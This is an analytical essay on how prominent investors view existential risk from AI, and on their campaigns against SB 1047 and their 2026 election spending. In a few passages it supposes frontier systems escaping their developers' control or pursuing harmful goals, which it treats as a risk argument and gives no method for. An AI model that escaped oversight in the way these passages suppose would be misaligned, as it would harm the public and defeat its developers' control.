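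The argument resurfaced in August 2026, when Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley treats regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, and called this "an overly simplified picture". David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, answered that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. Both are right about some laws. What a bill requires, and whether it exempts small developers, matters more than which companies support it.

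### Motives on both sides

Andreessen applies the argument from self-interest broadly. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to promote fear of AI is "probably a Bootlegger" and that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". By that standard, his own view is suspect too. He ends the essay by promising that his firm, a16z, will back as many AI builders as it can. At the industry's usual 2% fee, the $14.2 billion that a16z raised in the first half of 2026 would alone bring in about $280 million a year. The firm and its founders have also put $115 million into the 2026 elections, according to Common Dreams.

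Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, told Andreessen in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* that he had mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to promote their own investments. Andreessen replied sarcastically that none of Thompson's other guests did that. He later explained that he speaks publicly when what he has to say is "palatable for the people who rely on me", including the companies he invests in. That is an honest account of an investor's position, but it also means the public would be less likely to hear from him if he came to think AI was dangerous.

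We learn most from people's motives when they speak against their own interest. Alexander's examples include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Another is Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives.

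Alexander also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

Andreessen does fairly well on the same test. By 2011, long before a16z had large stakes in AI labs, he was already arguing that people underestimate technology. Those stakes therefore probably did not create his optimism, though they may make it harder for him to give up. He also asks a good question about people who build AI while warning against it, and advises readers to judge them by their actions rather than their words. The labs usually answer that others would build it anyway, perhaps less carefully,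 which may be true but is also very convenient for them.

Not all investors reach the conclusion that would suit them. Point Nine, which backs software startups, rejects Andreessen's reasoning. Another reply, *Why AI may not save the world*, is by a private-equity investor who is "MASSIVELY bullish on AI" but takes the danger seriously.

### The cost of delay

Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. His wording covers any slowdown, which would include OpenAI's voluntary two-week pause in 2026, though 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* took the target to be regulation.

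The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, complained that the manifesto declares beliefs without arguing for them and cites 56 allies but nobody who disagrees. Its claim that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths still deserves an answer, and rough arithmetic helps. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that slowing down delays this by one year. The delay would then lead to 6 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.7 points.

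These thresholds are low, and counting future generations would lower them further. Anyone who thinks that a year of extra safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should accept the delay. But Andreessen thinks the risk is zero, so in his view even a short delay would lead to deaths without making anyone safer. His conclusion depends almost entirely on whether he is right that AI cannot have dangerous goals. Someone who believes in the risk could also reject a delay that failed to reduce it, for example because the extra year benefited rival developers instead of safety research.

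The manifesto also argues, based on work by the economist William Nordhaus, that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to society. If so, a company deciding how fast to move gives too little weight to the benefits for society, which is a reason to encourage it. But it also gives too little weight to any harm to outsiders, and Nordhaus's figure can't show whether this reason to restrain the company is stronger or weaker for frontier AI.

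Andreessen's best example is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution has held back, with terrible consequences. Many energy researchers agree that nuclear power is far safer than coal. He also argues from his experience with social media that once governments and activists have a way to restrict something, they always demand more restrictions. This belief may explain why he concedes so little about AI. If the public can only choose between more or less caution about all technology, admitting one real danger makes every technology harder to build. But this political reason for playing down a risk has no bearing on how large the risk is.

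### China and Reagan

China matters so much to Andreessen because he expects AI to be powerful enough to give one country global dominance. This fits poorly with his comparison of AI to a toaster. Who owns AI matters enormously if it always obeys its owner, but winning the race to build a very capable system matters much less if that system might escape anyone's control.

A more defensible position between these two is that the risk may depend on how careful the developer is, and that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that lead to work on safety. That is a good reason to want to be ahead, but not to go as fast as possible once ahead. China's government also has an obvious interest in keeping control of AI, since its ruling party censors chatbots and is unlikely to want an AI that ignores its orders. The United States and China could negotiate on the basis of that shared interest.

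Andreessen recommends the strategy that Ronald Reagan used against the Soviet Union. Reagan greatly expanded military spending, but he also signed a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and let each country inspect the other's sites. His strategy therefore fits building up strength and then negotiating verified limits at least as well as it fits an unrestricted race.

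### What Andreessen has said since

Andreessen was still making the argument about China in May 2025, when he told a16z's investors that Chinese models carry Chinese values, which could spread through other countries' law, education and healthcare, according to TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen at a16z LP Day* (2025). DeepSeek's success that year helped his case by showing that the American lead was smaller than many people had assumed.

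Andreessen makes a somewhat different argument in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a podcast from April. He says the world is messy and has eight billion people, so change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect. This is more plausible than the claim that AI has no goals, and evidence could prove it wrong. But it is compatible with serious danger later. It also weakens the manifesto's case against delay, because if hospitals take years to adopt new AI models, developing those models a few months later would cause fewer deaths than if hospitals adopted them immediately.

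However, how fast society adopts AI is not a reliable guide to how fast AI improves. In a 2026 reply to another sceptic, Alexander argues that models that are better at translation and programming also tend to be better at planning and working independently over long periods. If that continues, a lab could have a dangerous system before most companies had learned to use the previous model.

In May 2026 Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term impact would be overwhelmingly positive and that it extends human thinking rather than replacing it (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). He has also dismissed reports of AI job losses as "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. Yet he told Rogan that a future programmer would oversee an organisation of thousands of bots. Andreessen could reply that people still set those bots' goals,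 but that is a claim about how well people control AI, and his point that AI is not alive does not settle it.

Torenberg has moved further from the 2023 essay, at least for the sake of argument. He wrote during Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military use of its models. He reasons that if Amodei is right about AI, it resembles a nuclear weapon, and an elected government rather than a private company should control it. He adds that it is reasonable to wish nobody had invented superhuman AI. In 2023 Andreessen mocked scientists who worry about their own inventions by quoting President Truman, who called Robert Oppenheimer a "crybaby". Torenberg retells the same story to argue that the government should decide how to use such inventions.

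## What other leading investors say about AI risk

Marc Andreessen's claim that AI cannot have dangerous goals is unusual even among investors who share his optimism. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks superhuman AI is far off, while Masayoshi Son of SoftBank expects it within a decade and thinks it will be friendly. Other investors accept that AI could be disastrous but fear other things more, such as Chinese dominance or a world government. A few want to slow AI development, including some who have invested heavily in it.

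### Investors who dismiss the danger

Huang told the podcast No Priors in January 2026 that a "God AI", a single model that masters everything from human language to proteins and physics, might arrive on "biblical scales" of time. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* also reports his main complaint about pessimists, that when 90% of the messages about AI are about the end of the world, they scare people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He granted that the pessimists say many sensible things.

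Some spending makes AI both safer and more useful. For example, a medical model that checks its answers against the literature is a better product and less likely to harm a patient. But there is little sign that fear is keeping investors away, since the industry is raising record sums. Fear of AI also attracts some investment, including Nvidia's own stake in Safe Superintelligence.

Huang's language became harsher during the year. In March he said that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). That spring he called talk of an existential threat "ridiculous" and blamed it on chief executives with a "God complex", although he still supported guard rails, as Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*. By July he was calling the idea "complete nonsense", according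 to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In September he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0%, according to Revell's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (2026).

That last figure covers only about four years. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Most of that risk could fall after 2030. Both numbers are personal judgements. Huang's description of God AI also sets too high a threshold for danger, because an AI system would not need to master proteins and physics to be dangerous. Skill at hacking, persuasion and planning might be enough.

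Huang wants companies to develop AI as fast as they safely can under existing law, including product liability and cybersecurity rules. He adds that Nvidia would lose value if AI proved unsafe. These incentives work well for harms that a court can measure and a company can afford to pay for. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster costing a thousand times its value, and after an extinction there would be no courts to enforce liability.

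Son believes in superhuman AI far more than Huang does. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people could exist within ten years, and that he was born to bring it about. When he met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, in December 2025, he compared the future relationship between AI and people to the one between people and their dogs, and said that AI would have no reason to eat people because it does not need protein.

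This is not much comfort, because people have wiped out many species they never ate, often by taking over their land. The usual argument for existential risk is likewise about competition for resources. Dogs do well because their owners are fond of them, and nobody yet knows how to make sure a superhuman AI would care about people.

Vinod Khosla said in December 2023 that the risk of a sentient AI killing everyone was "not worthy of conversation" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). In a 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he argued that the West should worry more about losing the AI race to China. The investor Elad Gil, in *AI safety*, distinguishes the danger of people misusing AI as a tool from the danger of AI competing with people as a digital life form. Khosla takes the first danger seriously when the user is a hostile state,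 and dismisses the second. But an AI could pursue a harmful goal without being sentient, so sentience is as irrelevant here as being alive is in Andreessen's argument.

### Investors who fear something else more

David Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until May 2026. His views are harder to classify. According to *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman, 2024), he wrote in posts he later deleted that if OpenAI might succeed in building AGI, that was "a reason for concern". In 2025 he and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast repeatedly agreed that existential risk from AI is real. Zvi Mowshowitz credits them for this in *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In Podcast*, an otherwise scathing review. One of the speakers put China's chance of winning the AI race at 30% and the existential risk lower.

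Sacks made his best argument in an August 2025 post, which *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that the leading models had similar scores and that labs kept overtaking one another, whereas "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He also argued that models still did not set their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their work. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the situation could change.

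This was reasonable evidence that no take-off had begun by then. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the theory predicts a take-off only once AI can do much of the work of AI research. METR's tentative estimate that AI use explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this feedback may have started. Sacks is right that competition limits the power of any single company, but the risk doesn't depend on one lab pulling ahead. Five evenly matched labs could each build a system that escapes their control, and close competition leaves them less time for testing.

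At Davos in January 2026 he called American pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that 1,200 different state AI laws could make the country lose the AI race. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports the survey he relied on, in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. His concern about conflicting state laws is fair. The survey is weaker evidence that pessimism could lose the race, since American labs had built many of the world's best models despite it.

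Sacks also blames a "doomer industrial complex", a network of organisations that he says effective altruist billionaires fund to promote global control of AI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and some of its members prioritise existential risks.) Fortune (2025) cites Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, as saying that the movement is far less unified than Sacks suggests. One critic's map of the network lists hundreds of separate entities. Even if these organisations shared a funder, that would not make their arguments wrong. By September 2026 Sacks was telling CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the risks "can be managed".

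Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir and the venture firm Founders Fund, was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study how advanced AI could go wrong, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. He still counts AI among the existential risks. But in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said that people's default answer to all such risks is "one-world governance". His fellow investor Joe Lonsdale discusses this remark sympathetically in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Thiel wants people to weigh the danger of a totalitarian world state alongside the other risks, according to d'Ancona in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*.

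In his lectures and in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay written with Sam Wolfe and published in First Things, Thiel identifies the ruler of such a state with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. The ruler would take power by constantly warning of catastrophe and promising peace and safety. Thiel argues that AI safety researchers are unknowingly helping to build the institutions such a ruler would need.

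The argument also has a secular version, which *EA as Antichrist* sets out. Without economic growth, people fight over a fixed pool of resources. AI is the only technology likely to produce much growth soon, so society should accept more risk from it. Arc quotes Thiel as saying that existential risk "pushes us towards stagnation and distracts us from it".

Thiel has a point about enforcement. Permanently preventing every dangerous training run might require monitoring computers all over the world, and a government with that power would be very hard to remove. Nick Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous technologies in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many philosophers would count a permanent totalitarian state as an existential catastrophe.

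But governments can cooperate on a danger without forming a world government. Nearly every country accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example. Superhuman AI could make world domination much easier for whoever controlled it, so a fear of tyranny is also a reason to regulate AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, adds that a theory in which regulators serve the Antichrist leaves no room to discuss whether a particular rule is well designed.

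Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a longtime partner at the venture firm Greylock, makes a more careful case for going ahead. In *Superagency* (2025), which he wrote with Greg Beato, he argues that developers should release AI to many people in stages and fix problems as they appear. That approach works for failures small enough to recover from. On existential risk, he argues separately that people should consider AI's effect on all such risks together, because AI adds a danger of its own but could help prevent pandemics or deflect asteroids.

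Whether the total goes up or down depends on how large the risk from AI is compared with the risks AI could remove. In 2020 Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%. His estimates for all other causes add up to about 9%, mostly from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. On those figures, even an AI that eliminated every other risk would slightly raise the total. But if the risk from AI is only 1%, Hoffman is right as long as AI removes more than a ninth of the other risk.

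Slowing down would also only delay the protection AI could offer against other risks. If those risks add up to 9% over a century, spread evenly, they come to about 0.09 percentage points a year. Even if AI could remove all of them, a one-year delay would reduce the total risk as long as it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.09 percentage points.

### Investors who want to slow down or regulate

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has warned about AI for more than a decade while also investing in companies that develop it. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led a $124 million round for Anthropic. He hoped to gain some influence over the labs and to take the place of investors who cared only about profit. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calling for labs to pause the training of more powerful models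 for six months.

Tallinn said that year that he had not met anyone at an AI lab who put the risk of a next-generation model "blowing up the planet" below 1%. The lab staff who talk to him may be more worried than most, but even a 1% risk would be far higher than other industries accept. His published priorities include certifying data centres, limiting the speed of AI development and making it possible to shut AI systems down worldwide.

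Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is an obvious difficulty because it helped fund another competitor at the frontier. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety. Tallinn acknowledged the problem to the news site Semafor in April 2023, saying it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "this is proliferation".

The same month, the British investor Ian Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He used "God-like AI" to mean a system that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He wrote that the compute used to train AI models had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, while fewer than 100 people at the leading labs worked on making such systems safe. He objected that a few private companies were making decisions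 without democratic oversight that could affect every life on Earth.

Hogarth proposed an "Island", a secure facility where researchers under government control would develop the most powerful systems. Companies could continue to build narrower ones. This would slow the race among companies, but it would give whoever ran the Island a great deal of power. Countries that did not take part could build their own, and the race would continue between governments. Two months later, the British government appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

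The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones bases his view of AI risk mainly on what people in the industry have told him. In May 2025 he said on CNBC that AI posed an imminent threat to humanity and called on the government to act. He described a private conference at which a leading AI developer said he was buying land in the Midwest and stocking up on food. The developer thought it might take an accident that killed 50 to 100 million people before the world took the threat seriously. This second-hand account from an anonymous source shows that at least one person building AI is frightened, but surveys of researchers are a much better guide to how common the fear is.

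### Whether views follow holdings

| Investor | Main interest in AI | View of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Runs Nvidia and owns a large stake in it | Dismisses it |
| Son | SoftBank's stakes in OpenAI and the chip designer Arm | Expects friendly superintelligence |
| Khosla | His firm's early stake in OpenAI | Dismisses it; worries about China |
| Sacks | Craft Ventures' technology investments | Thinks it manageable; worries about China |
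| Thiel | Palantir and Founders Fund, which has invested in OpenAI | Worries more about world government |
| Hoffman | Early backer of OpenAI; co-founder of the AI company Inflection | Thinks AI may reduce total risk |
| Tallinn | Early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic | Wants strict limits on AI development |
| Hogarth | More than 50 AI start-ups by 2023 | Wants to slow the race |
| Jones | A hedge fund that trades technology shares | Wants government action |

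Everyone in the table has a financial interest in AI, so that interest alone cannot explain their disagreement. Khosla and Tallinn each backed a frontier lab early and came to opposite conclusions. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has warned about existential risk for more than a decade. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

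An investor's views on AI risk are easier to judge alongside what that investor would lose from a slowdown. Huang sells chips to most of the leading labs, so a general limit on training would hurt him whichever lab was ahead. His fortune has grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began, according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang is begging you to stop being so negative about AI*. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine optimist.

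The limits Tallinn wants would restrict Anthropic, in which he owns shares, as well as its rivals. He is therefore arguing against his financial interest, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

Changes over time also help separate belief from self-interest. Craft Ventures moved to sell its stakes in xAI and Meta when Sacks began advising the White House, according to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025). If those holdings had been the main source of his optimism, he should have become more cautious. Instead he became more dismissive of AI risk, so his political role may have mattered more. The test is imperfect because he still held hundreds of other stakes in companies with ties to AI in November 2025, by the New York Times's count. Sacks disputed the newspaper's account of his conflicts of interest.

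Thiel's case for AI suits his investments, but he opposed regulation for decades before frontier labs existed. Investors' beliefs can also shape what they invest in. Son puts enormous sums into OpenAI because he expects superintelligence, and someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason both to invest in it and to fear it.

Money may have more influence on what investors say in public and which remedies they accept. A venture firm raising money needs its limited partners to be enthusiastic about AI. Khosla's firm, for example, is seeking $6.2 billion for three new funds, according to Private Equity International's *Khosla seeks $6.2bn for three new funds, including $4bn for 10th flagship*. But nine outspoken investors are too few to establish a pattern, and the many who say nothing may think differently.

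### Surveys, voluntary commitments and checks for harm

Two widely reported surveys covered chief executives and fund managers, but neither measured how many venture investors expect an AI catastrophe or how many would accept lower returns to avoid one. At a Yale summit in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most of them ran companies rather than investment funds, and they were not a random sample. Bank of America regularly asks fund managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would severely damage markets. In November 2025, 45% chose an AI bubble, which threatens share prices rather than human survival.

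There is some evidence about what venture firms are willing to promise. In November 2023 more than 35 of them signed a set of voluntary commitments on responsible AI. Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst co-founded, organised the effort with support from the US Department of Commerce. The firms agreed to make reasonable efforts to encourage the companies they fund to do five things:

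- get support for responsible AI throughout the organisation
- be transparent about their AI systems
- forecast risks and benefits
- test products for safety
- keep making improvements

Some founders and investors objected that this would burden start-ups with procedures that large companies could handle more easily. The commitments also require very little of the investors themselves. A firm can send its companies a checklist and say it has made a reasonable effort, and it does not have to refuse any investment. Encouragement is likely to work best at a young company where the investor has a board seat. It would have much less effect at a frontier lab that can choose among dozens of investors, although a failure there could do the most harm.

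Research on how venture firms choose companies gives little sign that they look for this kind of harm. Paul Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020). Nearly half called the management team the most important factor in choosing an investment. The other factors, such as the product, the market and the valuation, also concerned the company's prospects rather than its effects on outsiders. This partly reflects the questions asked, so some firms may have considered effects that the survey didn't record.

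Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) examined 50 of the largest venture firms and three start-up accelerators, and found that almost none had an adequate process for checking whether their investments might violate human rights. Such checks concern harms like surveillance and discrimination, so a firm could do them well and still overlook the danger of losing control of AI. But firms that do not check for these familiar harms probably do not check for less familiar ones either.

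## Investors' campaigns against AI regulation, from SB 1047 to the 2026 midterms

The responsible-AI commitments of 2023 required very little of venture firms. When California proposed binding rules a few months later, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors campaigned against them: Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which buys small stakes in hundreds of new companies a year. By 2026, a16z was also spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

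### What SB 1047 required of developers

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

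Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The definition also included similar damage done by a model acting with little human supervision.

Before training a model, SB 1047 would have required a developer to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and publish a safety protocol. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to California's attorney general within 72 hours.

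The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence. But the bill required no licence and set no limit on the size of models.

### Which of the investors' claims were accurate

a16z set up a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-up founders. The letter's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse".

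That claim was false. The bill at first required companies to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying under oath. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) explained that an honest prediction that turned out wrong would therefore not have been a crime. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) largely accepted this in its reply and made a better argument, that company officers would have had to swear to very uncertain judgements, and their lawyers would have told them to list every imaginable risk, which would have made the statements less useful.

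Both firms also warned that the bill would burden start-ups. a16z argued that young companies often exceeded the $100 million threshold, but it cited how much they had raised, whereas the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. It also compared the bill to 1990s export controls that restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than today's phones. That warning is fair for limits based on computing power alone, but SB 1047 also set a minimum cost, so a start-up with $50 million to spend on training would have stayed exempt however cheap chips became. a16z had a stronger argument about fine-tuning, for which the bill set no minimum cost at the time.

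Another dispute concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics said the shutdown requirement would ban them in practice, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the wording applied this limit only to modified versions, and the final text extended it to original models. Developers still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified copies would not cause critical harm, even though nobody can recall a model after publishing it. The bill might therefore have discouraged companies from releasing very capable open models. Whether that would have been good or bad depends on how safe those models are.

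Y Combinator also claimed that companies outside California would escape the rules. Wiener said the rules would apply to any developer doing business in the state, but a16z replied that the bill's text contained no such condition. A court might have had to settle that question.

Wiener himself wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but the bill's final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat.

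In August 2024 lawmakers removed the perjury penalty and the proposed regulatory agency from SB 1047, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard courts have long applied. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits some of the changes to Anthropic's advice. a16z's Martin Casado dismissed the changes as cosmetic, though they met several of the investors' objections. In July Wiener had complained that neither firm had proposed another way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

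### The veto and SB 53

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047. After it was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lovely recounts in *Lies and deception* that OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed it. The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 to 15, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

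Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting.

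The first reason is almost the opposite of the investors' main complaint, which was that the bill would apply to too many small developers. The second is closer to a16z's view that the law should address harmful uses of AI rather than its development. The investors' lobbying may have made a veto politically easier, but Newsom's stated reasons are weak evidence that their arguments persuaded him.

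A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. But it leaves out SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and large penalties.

### The push for a single national rule

Investors also wanted Congress to stop states from passing laws like these. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, failed twice in Congress in 2025. In December President Trump issued an executive order meant to block states from enforcing their own AI rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to rely on lawsuits and its control of federal funds. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it called on Congress to preempt state laws.

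Investors argue that a start-up selling software across the country could face dozens of different state laws. In a hypothetical case where twenty states each pass a law that costs the start-up $50,000 in legal work, the $1 million total would use up a third of a $3 million funding round but would be negligible for OpenAI. A single national rule would also prevent one large state from effectively setting policy for everyone.

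This is a good argument about laws such as Colorado's, which covers AI in decisions like hiring and lending and so affects many ordinary businesses. It is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The effect of preempting state AI laws depends largely on what Congress would replace them with. An equally strict federal law would simplify compliance without lowering safety standards. If Congress overrode the state laws and added little, frontier labs would be left with mostly voluntary commitments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called preemption "too blunt", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

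### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports a single national framework for AI. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group explicitly aims to protect the pace of progress by opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

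Reuters reports that by October 2026 a16z and its two founders had given the group $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna had given $25 million. The network's super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed, which tracks campaign money. So nearly all of their disclosed money came from a16z, its founders and the Brockmans. The other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

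By May, a16z and its founders were the largest known donor bloc in the 2026 elections, according to Latin Times. Less than half of the $115 million they put into the elections went to Leading the Future. Another large part went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs Leading the Future. But its policy chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the group. The director of the group's nonprofit arm also described OpenAI as one of his funders in a text message to Transformer, according to the publication's article *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that any part of the network had received money from OpenAI.

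The main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, so each party's voters see ads made for them. The nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy ads and doesn't have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission routed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, as Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*.

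The advertising mostly avoids AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that in Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Fairshake had used the same method in 2024, when it spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency. Even when the advertisements shown to voters are about prices or immigration, politicians know who paid for them and why. If the method works, a few well-publicised defeats can make hundreds of other legislators more cautious.

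### Public First and the competing totals

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency rules for frontier labs and limits on exports of advanced chips, and it opposes preemption. Its nonprofit arm has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic raises money from venture firms, so investors' money has indirectly helped pay for both campaigns.

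Public First has many of the same faults as its rival. Its nonprofit can hide donors' names, and the candidate advertising on both sides is so generic that it rarely reveals what the donors want. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in chip export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, but the transparency rules would apply to Anthropic too.

Published totals for the two networks differ widely, mainly because they count different things:

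| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by the widest count | $140 million | $80 million |
| Donations reported by super PACs, July 2026 | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Super PAC spending on races, July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Total spending reported in November | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |

The $140 million that Leading the Future announced in April includes money held by its affiliated groups and seems to include pledges. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that one of those groups, Build American AI, held about $50 million at the end of August. That could explain much of the gap between the $140 million and the election filings. Pledges may also explain why the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) linked $100 million to a16z when the filings show $50 million.

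Transfers within a network can also inflate totals. Leading the Future moved $20 million to its two affiliates in the second quarter, and adding up the receipts of all three committees would count that money twice. Public First's super PACs appear to have spent more than they raised, probably because super PACs have to report spending on races sooner than they report donations.

Estimates of spending on congressional races agree much more closely. The two networks' totals add up to $45.5 million by July. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted $43.3 million in mid-July, according to WYSU (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found at least $44 million by the end of June.

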